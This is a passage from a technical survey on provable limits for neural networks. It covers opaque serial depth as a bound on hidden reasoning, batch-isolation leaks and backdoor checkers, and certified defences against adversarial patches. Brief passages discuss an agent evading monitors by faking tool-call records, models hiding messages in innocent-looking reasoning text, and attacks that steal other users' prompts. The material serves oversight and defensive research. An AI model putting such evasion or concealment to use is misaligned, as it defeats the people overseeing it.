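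These conditions concern the architecture, the training recipe and the planned deployment, so an auditor can check them before training begins, without judging how the finished model writes. The score therefore stays the same even if reinforcement learning makes the reasoning text unreadable. Sheffield and colleagues accept this weakness deliberately because they want a measure that developers can use when deciding which models to train.

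NLS depth, Sheffield and colleagues' version of the measure, lets each gate compute any function of two 32-bit values and allows up to 10²⁶ gates. One gate can therefore combine several simple operations. With this and other shortcuts, the bound for Gemma 3 1B falls from 4,490 to 1,954. Bounds are therefore comparable only if analysts use the same method and search equally hard for shortcuts. For models with secret architectures, Sheffield and colleagues suggest reporting depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, with both calculated in the same way.

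For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of length d and a text of S tokens, they give the approximation

NLS depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. In the open-weight models they examined, depth does closely follow the number of layers, and no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. Depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active weights. If that pattern and recent growth in training compute continue, depth will rise by about 22% a year and double every three to four years.

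DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3 have unusually high depth for their number of layers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs two iterative normalisation procedures in every layer, each about 100 steps long, adding 12,200 steps over 61 layers. Each procedure handles only 16 numbers and has no trained weights, so it could hardly carry out hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this result a flaw in their measure. They are more concerned about Kimi-K3, which replaces some ordinary attention with a method that updates a running state.

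A model with a running state can be shallower than the table suggests. Mamba, another design of this type, normally processes a text one token at a time, but an equivalent calculation can process the tokens in parallel with only a modest increase in depth. Circuit depth depends on the function being computed, not on how the software runs it, so Mamba is only moderately deeper than a transformer. A model that feeds its final vector back 1,000 times, however, has 1,000 times the depth of a single pass. Summaries, saved notes and messages exchanged with other agents add no depth when they are written as text.

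### What OpenAI has disclosed

In early September 2026, just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that the model was a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers several times for each token. Running all the layers k times multiplies the opaque serial depth by about k. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded on X that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4" (post reproduced in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, 2026). Kahn's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...* (2026) reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers also said the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

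The machine-learning writer Raschka notes that looping adds hidden computation before each token, just as ordinary layers do. Looping does not by itself suppress written reasoning. A 32-layer model that runs through its layers twice is about as deep as a 64-layer model that runs once, so a low depth would be reassuring in either design.

However, OpenAI's statement doesn't give outsiders a bound they can check, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's architecture or said how it counted the steps. The choice of GPT-4 as the reference also matters. Sheffield and colleagues point out that OpenAI's more recent models may have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors.

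The number of loops may also be easy to change. Ryan Greenblatt, one of Sheffield's co-authors, raised the possibility that OpenAI had set a low number for release but could raise it later. Huginn, a research model from 2025, was trained with an average of 32 loops and could run 64 in tests. A depth bound for such a model holds only for a given loop setting, so relying on the bound also means trusting the software that enforces the setting. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation that published Sheffield and colleagues' work, wants AI companies to report architectural information regularly and have outsiders verify it, using opaque serial depth as the measure.

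### What the restriction costs

A developer who forbids opaque feedback gives up whatever capability it would bring. The most detailed estimate on a small scale comes from Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*. Their model still writes ordinary tokens, but it also passes its final vector from each position to the first layer at the next. The new input is

u_t = (W_H h_{t−1}) ⊙ σ(W_G e_t)

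where h_{t−1} is the previous final vector, e_t is the vector for the token just written, W_H and W_G are trained matrices, σ turns each number into one between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The token thus acts as a filter on the vector. The calculation adds less than 1% to the work of generating a token.

Writing T tokens with L layers involves up to about T × L layers of sequential computation, with or without feedback. In a standard transformer, the chain of computation has to pass through a word after every L layers. With feedback, it can continue from the beginning of the output to the end without passing through the words, so the opaque depth grows with the length of the output. A reader might not notice the difference because the model still produces readable text.

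Feedback makes training harder because each input depends on the output at the previous position, so the model can no longer process all positions of a training text at once. Wang, Cai and colleagues approximate the feedback by running the whole text through the model two or three times, shifting the final vectors one position forward each time. They train mostly without feedback and add these passes near the end.

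The table gives scores, in percent, for models with one billion weights after they had learned to follow instructions. The feedback model trained on 400 billion tokens, and extra passes raised its training compute to the equivalent of 600 billion tokens. The last two columns use the same weights.

| Test | Standard, 400 billion tokens | Standard, 1 trillion tokens | Feedback model, feedback off | Feedback model, feedback on |
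|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 68.4 | 70.1 | 68.1 | 73.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 46.4 | 47.4 | 45.4 | 48.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 44.9 | 50.0 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| MBPP (programming) | 40.3 | 41.9 | 40.2 | 42.3 |

Turning feedback on, a mode in which the model also processed the prompt twice, raised the scores by two to five percentage points. With feedback off, the model performed about as well as the standard model trained on the same number of tokens, so the gain seems to come from the feedback. On three of the four tests, the feedback model also beat the standard model trained on a trillion tokens, although that model used a different batch size, which may have affected its scores.

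Wang, Cai and colleagues estimate that the benefit roughly equals that of training on 1.5 times as many tokens. The extra passes increased training compute by a factor of 1.28 to 1.5, so by that estimate the method saves training data but little or no training compute. Feedback did not consistently help on MATH-500 before instruction training, and it made little difference to creative writing or instruction following after instruction training.

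Before instruction training, the model also often wrote shorter reasoning with feedback on when it had no examples to copy, as one would expect if some intermediate results stayed in the vector. The effect was weaker after instruction training. Wang, Cai and colleagues suspect that the training examples taught the model to write everything out again, because they came from models without feedback.

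Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched standard models with 50% to 90% less computing power. But more loops do not always help. According to an AI-prepared literature summary in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, Huginn's average of 32 loops at 3.5 billion weights remains the highest among the larger published models. Ouro used four, and Loopie, with 20 billion weights, used two. If large models gain little from further loops, a rule that allowed a few and forbade hundreds might reduce capability only slightly. None of these experiments establishes what opaque feedback would add to a frontier model.

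### What a depth bound leaves open

Thousands of steps in a row may be enough for a good deal of hidden reasoning. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, asked experts on circuit complexity about this kind of argument. Their shared view so far is that a bound has to be very low to be of much use. Complexity theory gives some support to the general idea. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning in a Markov decision process, where each action leads to new situations with known probabilities. Under widely believed conjectures, no reasonably sized circuit can solve this problem in general if its depth grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. But that result is about how the required depth grows as problems get larger, and doesn't imply that 4,490 steps are too few for any particular plan.

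Some harmful behaviour may also need little planning. Between two tokens, an agent trying to evade its monitors may only need to think of faking the record of its tool calls. That could give it somewhere unmonitored to work out the rest of its escape. And a depth bound does not restrict parallel work, so a model can compare many short plans at once.

Even when a long computation has to pass through text, the text need not describe that computation faithfully. A model could use innocent-looking sentences as a code. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer can in principle hide information in its reasoning in a way that no monitor can detect. The architecture allows information to pass through tokens, and although each token carries only a few bits, a long text can carry many.

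Readable text may also fail to explain a model's answer. A diffusion language model might write "The answer is 8" in one draft and "The answer is 7" in the next. Because the model produces readable tokens at every step, its opaque depth is only that of one revision, but the drafts don't show why the answer changed.

Models are also doing more reasoning without writing it down, even without a large increase in depth. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that improvements in pretraining have made OpenAI's models much more capable even when they use no written reasoning.

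## Automated checks on published model files

The theorems so far treat a model as serving one user at a time. In practice, a server combines several users' requests into a batch and runs them through the network together to make much better use of the hardware. Users assume that strangers in the same batch cannot affect their answers. The architecture of an ordinary dense transformer supports this assumption because attention stays within one request, so no connection runs from one user's row of the batch to another's. This property, called batch isolation, is non-interference between users.

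Some models are built without batch isolation to make them faster, and a malicious edit could remove it from any model. A published model file can list every operation the network performs, so a program can search the file for paths through which one user's input could affect another user's output.

### How a full expert breaks isolation

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router may send many tokens to one expert and few to another, which wastes computing power. Some implementations therefore give every expert the same fixed number of places:

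capacity = round(k · C · B · T / n)

Here B is the number of requests in the batch, T the number of tokens in each, k the number of experts per token, n the number of experts, and C a slack factor. With C = 1, there are just enough places if the router spreads the tokens evenly. Once an expert is full, the layer either sends further tokens to another expert or skips the full expert for them. In the second case, a token still reaches the next layer through the residual stream, but without that expert's contribution.

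*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) gives a small example of the consequence. Two users each send two tokens to a layer with two experts, each with two places, and the router ranks expert 1 first for all four tokens. The first user's tokens take both of expert 1's places, leaving none for the second user's. If the router had ranked expert 2 first for the first user's tokens, the second user's tokens would have fitted in expert 1. The second user's answer therefore depends on the first user's text even though nothing copies that text, which in Denning's terms is an implicit flow.

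Hayes and colleagues tested the effect on Mixtral-8x7B, an open model with eight experts in each layer. Their attack fails on the released model, which has no capacity limit. They added a limit of 38 tokens per expert for a batch of 96, and let the attacker write seven of the eight requests and choose their order. The attack then changed the model's most likely answer to "1+1=" from 2 to 1. It failed once each expert had room for half the tokens in the batch. They call this a proof of concept in a toy setting. Removing the limit restores isolation, while shuffling the batch only makes an attack harder.

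The same kind of dependence can also expose what a user wrote. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, studied expert-choice routing, in which each expert picks the tokens it scores highest from the whole batch. Whether an expert accepts one user's token depends on its scores for everyone else's, so an attacker's output can carry information about another user's prompt. They recovered 996 of 1,000 secret messages in full. However, each message was a single common English word, and the model consisted of Mixtral's first two layers, altered to use this routing. The attacker also had a copy of the weights, controlled the arrangement of the batch, and could resubmit requests alongside the same secret. Yona and colleagues judged the attack infeasible against real systems at the time.

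### Routing in current systems

Serving software can also cope with a busy expert without changing the router's choices. *RankCast* (Fu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that current systems typically rearrange experts across processors, make extra copies of popular ones, or load them in advance. For example, LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) describes how SGLang, a widely used open-source serving program, can spread tokens over duplicate experts. The duplicates have the same weights, so which copy a token gets doesn't affect the answer, apart from rounding.

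Some recent models also avoid capacity limits in training. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one that never drops a token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model in which a fixed function of the token's ID determines the experts used in the first few layers, so no other text, even in the same request, can influence which experts are used there.

But some newer methods still use batch-dependent routing because it saves time. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) reintroduces capacity limits in finished models, and reports that dropping 12% of the overloaded tokens made a version of Mixtral 85% faster. Other methods try to use fewer different experts per batch, because the processor has to fetch each one from memory. In *XShare* (2026), a batch of 32 tokens used 62% of all experts, and a batch of 64 used 95%. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) guarantees each token its top few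 experts and fills the remaining places from experts that the batch already needs. *BASE* (2026) caps the number of experts fetched for the whole batch.

Fu and colleagues' own method moves tokens off busy processors by changing only the tokens' lower-ranked experts. It processes prompts up to 19% faster and reduces average quality by less than one percentage point, but that average doesn't measure isolation. With any of these methods, some of the experts chosen for a user's tokens depend on who else is in the batch, so non-interference fails.

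Expert-choice routing is also still in development. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that developers can convert existing diffusion models to it by replacing only the router. Each expert then selects from the tokens processed in one pass. These all belong to the same user if the server processes one request at a time, but if it pools several requests, tokens from different users compete for places in each expert.

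### A label for every number

*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) presents the Batch Isolation Checker, the most direct attempt to prove batch isolation automatically. The researchers were mainly worried about deliberate sabotage, in which someone edits a model file before a company downloads it, adding operations that move data between users' rows when a secret phrase appears. In Gemma-2B, which has more than 4,000 operations, 19 extra operations were enough for two such attacks and added 8 kilobytes to a 5.7-gigabyte file. Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss the attacks because the test questions would not contain the phrase.

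The checker does not have to guess the phrase. It reads a file in ONNX, a standard format that describes a model as a graph of operations, and gives every number in the computation a label showing whose data may have influenced it. Each user's inputs start with that user's label, and the weights start with a neutral one. The checker then carries the labels through the graph with a rule for each type of operation:

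- An operation on one number, such as replacing a negative value with zero, keeps the label.
- Adding or multiplying two numbers combines their labels.
- A matrix multiplication, or a maximum over many numbers, combines the labels of all the numbers that feed into each result.
- Reshaping an array moves the labels along with the numbers.

Operations that look up entries by position need special rules because the position itself can carry information. If the position is a constant, the checker can work out which entry the operation reads. If it is random, the checker has to allow for every possible position, so it also marks which numbers are random.

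At the end, the checker examines the labels on each user's output. The model passes if every output has only its owner's label.

Storing a complete set of labels for every number would be expensive. With 64 users, there are 2⁶⁴ possible sets. But the checker only needs to know whether a number depends on no user, one user or several. Küchler and colleagues therefore number the users and store just the smallest and largest label in each set. Two labels combine as

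(a, b) ⋆ (c, d) = (min(a, c), max(b, d))

A set of user numbers has exactly one member if its smallest and largest members are equal, so the label (3, 3) means user 3 alone and (1, 3) means a mixture. The label (1, 3) doesn't show whether user 2 contributed, but the model fails the check either way. The neutral label, (+∞, −∞), doesn't change any label it is combined with. Operations never raise the minimum or lower the maximum, so a mixture can't become a single user's label.

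Suppose two users each send two numbers. The network doubles each number, finds the largest result in the whole batch, and divides every result by it.

| Step | User 1's numbers | Label | User 2's numbers | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1, 4 | (1, 1) | 3, 8 | (2, 2) |
| Double each number | 2, 8 | (1, 1) | 6, 16 | (2, 2) |
| Find the largest in the batch | 16 | (1, 2) | 16 | (1, 2) |
| Divide by the largest | 0.125, 0.5 | (1, 2) | 0.375, 1 | (1, 2) |

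Doubling is element-wise, meaning it treats each number separately. It combines (1, 1) with the neutral label of the constant 2 and gives (1, 1) again. The maximum combines (1, 1) with (2, 2) and gives (1, 2), and the division passes this label on to both outputs. User 1's output should have the label (1, 1), so the checker flags the model. User 1's output does depend on user 2's input. If user 2 had sent 80 instead of 8, user 1 would have received 0.0125 and 0.05. If the network had found the largest number separately for each user, the labels would have stayed at (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the model would have passed.

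The rules for arithmetic don't use the values of the weights, so passing the check is essentially a structural guarantee, although changing a constant that selects a position might void it. The checker is conservative, like a Denning-style check, and would flag the model even if the network multiplied the shared maximum by zero before using it.

### What the survey found

Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on public models from the ONNX Community, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They took all 519 repositories with permissive licences and kept the 8-bit integer and 16-bit floating-point versions of each model where available. This gave 1,680 distinct files, about a terabyte of data.

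| Result | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved isolated | 361 | 21% |
| Leaking between users | 269 | 16% |
| Not decided | 1,050 | 63% |

A file could drop out at several points before the checker reached a result. It might fail ONNX's own validity test, the software might be unable to fix the size of every array in advance, or the model might not process batches at all. The checker needs a rule for every operation in the file, and it doesn't have rules for all of ONNX's operations. A missing result is therefore no evidence of a leak. The shares are also a poor guide to models in general, because the survey deliberately included 8-bit files, the kind in which the leak occurred.

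The cause of the leaks was dynamic quantization, which saves memory and time by rounding numbers to 8-bit integers from 0 to 255 while the model runs. The rounding needs a scale, which the ONNX operation computes as

scale = (largest value − smallest value) / 255

over the entire array, including every user's row. This is the same mistake as in the worked example. One user's unusually large number makes the rounding coarser for everyone else. None of it required a saboteur.

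Küchler and colleagues thought this leak might be difficult to exploit. In a follow-up paper, *Quantamination*, Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used it to recover another user's text from three small language models, the largest with 135 million weights. They recovered at least 99.6% of the tokens in the runs that finished within four hours. However, their batches held only two requests, and commercial services are noisier. When they sent the same prompt to one provider 20 times, the reported probabilities varied.

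Foerster and colleagues found that a scale shared across the batch was the default in one mode of vLLM, another widely used serving program, and in the quantization tools of ONNX Runtime and PyTorch. SGLang offered it as an option. Computing a separate scale for each token removes the leak completely, with little or no performance penalty. Many serving programs already do this, and it can be faster because the processor doesn't have to compare numbers across the whole batch.

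The check also takes little compute. Checking even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes on a server with 32 virtual processors and no graphics processor, and each file needs checking only once for a given set of input sizes.

That last condition is a serious limit, because a proof covers one batch size and one input length, and a saboteur could add operations that act only at other sizes. Küchler and colleagues therefore advise checking every variant that a company deploys. The checker also can't handle models whose array sizes depend on the data, or models that exist only as ordinary program code and not as an ONNX graph. It assumes that the compiler translates the graph correctly and that the server returns each output to the right person.

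The proof doesn't cover timing either. In a large mixture-of-experts model, the experts are spread across several processors, and each layer has to wait for the slowest one. *Trigger the Straggler* (2026) describes how text that concentrates work on one processor's experts delays the whole batch. Removing capacity limits doesn't prevent this, since the busy processor then has more tokens to process. One user can therefore affect how long the others wait, even if the others' answers don't change.

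### Padding and the softmax

Because the checker examines one size at a time, it can also miss a dependence on the sizes themselves. Some software pads shorter inputs with blank rows to match the longest in the batch, so the number of blank rows in one user's input depends on the length of someone else's. If the blank rows affect the result, isolation fails even though no content has passed between users.

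Sadek and Yilmaz (2026), in *Masked Attention Pooling Is Invariant to Padding and Permutation*, prove that one common operation can avoid this problem. Attention pooling reduces any number of vectors to a single weighted average. Pathology software, for example, uses it to combine thousands of small tiles from a microscope image. Suppose two real rows have the values 2 and 6 and equal scores, so the correct average is 4. A programmer adds p blank rows and sets their values and scores to zero. Each blank contributes nothing to the sum of values, but it adds e⁰ = 1 to the normalizer, the total by which the softmax divides. The result is

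8 / (2 + p)

which is about 2.67 with one blank row and 2 with two. The masked rows must therefore disappear from the normalizer as well.

Sadek and Yilmaz define the weight wᵢ as e^(sᵢ) for a real row with score sᵢ, and as zero for a masked row. The output is

Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ

or zero if there are no real rows. Adding a masked row adds zero to both sums, so the output doesn't change. The argument holds for any number of rows and any contents, and Sadek and Yilmaz checked it in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof.

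The mathematics is easy, but common ways of coding it go wrong. One is to give masked rows a score of −∞, as the mask theorem for attention requires. This removes them from the normalizer, but the computer still multiplies their contents by zero. If a masked row contains NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation), zero times NaN is NaN, which makes the whole output invalid. A blocked row can thus affect the output, which couldn't happen in ordinary arithmetic. Their code avoids this by also replacing the contents of masked rows with zeros.

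Sadek and Yilmaz then connect the theorem to that code, which uses JAX, a library for numerical programs. JAX can run a function symbolically and record its basic operations, a process called tracing. A tool called jax-lean translates the record into Lean, where a further proof shows that the recorded operations compute the formula above. Code that zeroed only the contents would fail at this step. But each trace has a fixed size, and they certified only two traces, one with three rows and one with five, with two numbers in each row. Lean verifies that the five-row program with two masked rows gives the same result as the three-row program.

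The proof about the code uses exact arithmetic, so it doesn't cover rounding. It also doesn't cover the compiled program or the usual version of the code, which subtracts the largest score from every score to keep the exponentials from growing too large. Sadek and Yilmaz tested that version separately, and it agreed with the formula up to rounding error.

### From the file to the running server

Rounding affects isolation because it makes a sum depend on the order of its additions. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, because the computer cannot store 10¹⁶ + 1 exactly, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Serving programs choose the order according to the size of the batch, among other things. A model can therefore have no connection between users in its diagram and still give a user slightly different results depending on the other requests in the batch.

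*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by running the same prompts alone and in various batches, then comparing the next-token scores bit by bit. Both models in the table are dense, so experts cannot be the cause. vLLM and SGLang have special modes that are meant to make results independent of the batch. The figures for those modes were measured with the same attention software as the default modes.

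| Serving program | Llama 3.1 8B: identical results out of 296 | Gemma 3 4B: identical results out of 296 |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 177 | 70 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant mode | 296 | 193 |
| SGLang, default | 156 | 81 |
| SGLang, deterministic mode | 296 | 206 |
| Vosti | 296 | 296 |

Qin and colleagues attribute the differences to the sizes of the calculations and how the server performs them. The differences probably reveal more about how busy the server is than about what other users wrote. They still violate strict non-interference, and an analysis of the model file would not find them.

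Vosti is their own serving program, and its proof covers much more of what runs. They require that the same prompt, with the same model, settings and random seed, always produce identical scores and tokens. This must hold whatever the other requests are, so those requests cannot affect a user's output.

Qin and colleagues use Verus, a proof tool for the Rust programming language, to verify the part of the program that schedules requests and reuses earlier results. They prove that each output depends only on the request's own text so far, provided that the routines on the graphics processor behave as specified. They use a second tool to prove that those routines carry out the same operations in the same order for a given request, whatever else is in the batch. To make this possible, Vosti fixes its choice of routines at the start and runs only verified ones.

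Vosti generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but it is slower than SGLang's deterministic modes and the default modes of both programs. A server that returned the same wrong answer every time would satisfy the guarantee.

Each of these proofs replaces some trust in software with a check, and leaves the rest in the trusted base.

| Proof | What it covers | What remains in the trusted base |
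|---|---|---|
| Mask theorem | Any network that applies the mask exactly | The code that builds and applies the mask, and everything that runs it |
| Batch Isolation Checker | One ONNX file at one set of input sizes | The checker's rules, the compiler and the server |
| Sadek and Yilmaz | The pooling formula at any size, and traced code at two sizes | The tracing and translation tools |
| Qin and colleagues | The serving program and its graphics routines, including rounding | The compiler for those routines, and the translation between the two halves of the proof |

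A proof about a diagram applies to running software only if the software does what the diagram shows, for every input size and every value a computer can store. Someone has to prove that separately or take it on trust. Customers of a hosted model also usually can't see which file or serving program the company is running. They can repeat the check on a public file, but they still need evidence that the company uses that file to answer their requests.

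## Certificates for the predictions of trained networks

The proofs in the previous sections establish that one thing cannot affect another. People who rely on a classifier usually want more, such as an assurance that a car won't mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign because of a sticker. The architecture alone can't guarantee this, because the sticker is part of the image the network has to process. But if the architecture limits how much of the network the sticker can reach, a program can check whether the rest of the trained network outweighs the part it reaches and, if so, issue a certificate, usually for one image.

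### How much of a network a sticker can touch

In a patch attack, the attacker may place a small square anywhere in the image and change every pixel inside it. A common test uses images 224 pixels wide and a patch 32 pixels wide, which covers about 2% of the image.

A typical image classifier computes a grid of features, each describing part of the image, and averages them to reach a decision. The pixels that can affect a feature are its receptive field. In ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, the receptive field is 483 pixels wide, which is larger than the whole image. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) attacked this network with patches covering 3% of the pixels, and it misclassified 99.9% of pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories.

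Their defence uses BagNet, a version of ResNet-50 with many of its 3×3 filters reduced to 1×1, so that each feature sees only a square 17 pixels wide. Let p be the width of the patch, r the width of the field, and s the stride, the distance between neighbouring fields. Along one side of the image, feature i sees pixels i·s to i·s + r − 1. A patch that covers pixels a to a + p − 1 overlaps this field exactly when

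a − r + 1 ≤ i·s ≤ a + p − 1

This range contains p + r − 1 whole numbers, and at most one in every s consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of s. The patch can therefore touch at most

⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

features per side. With a patch of 32, a field of 17 and a stride of 8, this gives ⌈48/8⌉ = 6, or a block of 36 features. An image 224 pixels wide has room for 26 such fields per side, so the patch can touch 36 of 676 features, about 5%. The limit is a structural guarantee, derived in the same way as the reachable sets for attention masks.

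### PatchGuard's masking step

If a network simply adds up its features, one enormous corrupted value can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones, so limiting the number of corrupted features is not enough. Each feature supplies some evidence for each class, and PatchGuard sets negative evidence to zero. For each class separately, it then finds the 6×6 window with the most evidence, deletes it, and adds up the rest. PatchGuard predicts the class with the highest total.

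The proof starts with a wrong class. Let t be the evidence for that class outside the window that the attacker controls, and let e be the evidence that the attacker puts inside it. The defence deletes the window with the most evidence, e′. The attacker's window is one of the candidates, so e′ ≥ e, and the final score is

t + e − e′ ≤ t

However large the attacker makes e, the wrong class cannot score more than it gets from the untouched features.

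At worst, the attacker can reduce the correct class's evidence in the controlled window to zero. The defence then deletes another window of genuine evidence, and the evidence that remains gives a lower limit on the correct class's score. A program compares this limit with the upper limit on each wrong class's score, for every possible window. If the correct class's lower limit is higher in every case, no patch of that size can change the answer.

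Suppose each feature in a row of six gives 4 points to "stop sign" and 1 point to "speed limit", and a patch can touch two neighbouring features. The attacker makes each of those two features give 0 points to the stop sign and 1,000 to the speed limit. Ordinary addition then gives the stop sign 16 points and the speed limit 2,004. With masking, the speed limit loses the two 1,000-point values and keeps 4 points, while the stop sign loses two more features and keeps 8. The stop sign wins, and because all the features are alike, it wins wherever the patch goes. If each feature had given the stop sign only 1.5 points, it could be left with only 3 points, fewer than the speed limit's 4. The clean image would still get the right answer, but that answer would have no certificate.

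Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the defence classifies correctly and for which this check succeeds. On ImageNet, PatchGuard reached 26.0% certified accuracy against a 32-pixel patch and 54.6% accuracy on clean images. Ordinary classifiers get more than 80% of clean images right, so the narrow fields reduce accuracy substantially. With only ten categories, the same method reached 86.7% certified and 95.0% clean accuracy.

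### Hiding the patch instead

A second approach covers parts of the image and checks whether the predicted label changes. PatchCleanser, a defence from 2022, uses a set of masks chosen so that any patch of the assumed size fits inside at least one of them. An image gets a certificate if the classifier labels it correctly under every pair of masks.

If an attacker later adds a patch to that image, the defence looks for a first mask under which the network's label stays the same whichever second mask is added. At least one such mask exists, because the patched and clean images are identical under a mask that hides the patch. A wrong label can't pass the test, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the right label. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to images with several labels.

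This argument works for any classifier, even one in which every feature depends on the whole image. The procedure around the network still restricts information flow, because in at least one run it replaces the patch's pixels, so they cannot influence that run's output. The disadvantage is that 36 masks require 666 runs for one image, 36 with single masks and 630 with pairs.

*PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) combines the two approaches. It starts with a vision transformer, which cuts the image into a 14×14 grid of squares and treats each square as a token. In the early layers, each token attends only to others in the same group, for example a strip two tokens wide. This is the block mask from the section on attention. A 32-pixel patch can overlap at most two of the seven strips. The defence runs these layers once, then hides groups of features instead of pixels and repeats only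 the remaining layers for each pair of masks.

The table shows results for a 32-pixel patch on ImageNet. The speeds come from one workstation graphics processor.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, no defence | 83.7% | 0% | 192 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177 |
| PatchCURE, all 12 layers restricted | 78.3% | 44.2% | 190 |
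| PatchCURE, first 6 layers restricted | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34 |
| PatchCURE, no layers restricted | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2 |

PatchGuard needs the restricted wiring because nothing else limits the corrupted features. PatchCURE uses it mainly for speed. Removing it gives the best certified accuracy but makes the defence about a hundred times slower. Restricted layers also spread the patch's influence over whole strips, so the masks have to hide more of the picture.

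### The best recent figures

The highest figures from 2025 or 2026 are 84.5% clean and 75.5% certified accuracy for the same patch size, reported in *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The method uses one round of masks, placed so that at least six cover each possible patch. If the labels for the masked images disagree and one label appears exactly six times, the method returns that label. Otherwise it returns the most common one.

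The certified figure of 75.5% calls for caution because the theorems establish how many masks cover each patch, which doesn't guarantee that the voting rule returns the right label. By the paper's formula, this setting needs 1,176 masks. If six hide the patch, 1,170 leave at least part of it visible. An attacker who could control the votes from those 1,170 could let one go to the right label and give the rest to a single wrong label. With the six votes from the masks that hide the patch, the right label would then appear seven times. No label would appear exactly six times, and the wrong label would win. A sound certificate would have to rule this out, so the 75.5% is not clearly comparable with PatchCURE's 61.6%.

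Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, still treat PatchCURE as the state of the art for masking defences. In their setup, PatchCURE reached 81.4% clean and 53.4% certified accuracy. They also point out that the usual certificate applies to a clean image, while in practice a camera may capture one that already contains a patch. Issuing a certificate whenever every pair of masks leaves the classifier's answer unchanged would cover such an image only if the patch has not fooled the underlying classifier. If it has, the mask that hides the patch changes the answer back, and the check fails.

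MRCert applies up to four masks at a time to deal with this case. With 32-pixel patches, it certified 24.8% of the attacked images that the underlying classifier got wrong, compared with none for PatchCURE. On clean images it had 81.3% accuracy and certified 39.5%. The guarantee assumes that each input has at most one patch of the stated size. It covers only whether the answer is the same as the system would have given without the patch, and that answer may itself be wrong.

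How many predictions can be certified depends on a network's training as well as its architecture. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied PatchCleanser to two ordinary traffic-sign classifiers and certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of test images. Training on masked images raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. The networks' connections stayed the same, so the gain came entirely from the weights.

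### Bound propagation

Masking works against an attacker who controls one small region. Many certificates for transformers instead cover small changes to many parts of the input at once, usually through bound propagation. A program replaces each input number with a range and works out, layer by layer, what range each later number could have. If the final ranges guarantee that the right answer scores highest, the network gives the right answer for every input in the starting ranges. The certificate for the toy network in the first section used the same kind of arithmetic.

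The ranges are often wider than they need to be. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but subtracting the ranges gives −1 to 1, because the calculation treats the two terms as if they could vary independently. Better methods bound each number between two linear functions of the input, such as 2x + 1, so that related terms can cancel. This works well for addition and for multiplication by fixed weights, but attention also multiplies numbers that both depend on the input.

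To compute an attention weight, the network turns the vector at the reading position into a query and the vector at the position being read into a key. It multiplies their entries in pairs and adds the products to get a score. Suppose one query entry q and one key entry k both lie between −1 and 1. A standard linear upper bound on their product is

qk ≤ q − k + 1

This bound is exact when q and k are both 1, but when q is 1 and k is −1, the product is −1 but the bound is 3. Another valid bound, −q + k + 1, is exact in the second case but gives 3 when q is −1 and k is 1. Using the smaller of the two bounds for every product would be tighter, but the result would no longer be linear, and the number of combinations to track would double with each product.

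Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, get around this by expressing the smaller of two bounds with ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero. Researchers already have good linear bounds for that function. They tested the method on ten small models that judge whether a text is positive or negative, including TinyBERT, a compressed language model. Each model had 140 tasks, in which the vectors for selected words could move a limited distance. For most of the 1,400 tasks, the new bounds were more precise than those of the leading earlier method, but the new method took somewhat longer. Like the conservative checks described earlier, it can still reject a safe model.

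Bounding the softmax loses information in a different way. Attention weights always add up to 1, but a program that bounds each weight separately doesn't use this constraint. Suppose three weights have the ranges 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5, and 0.2 to 0.4. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two weights to both be 0.5. But the lowest values add up to 1, so the only possible weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is the largest.

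### Where the difficulty lies

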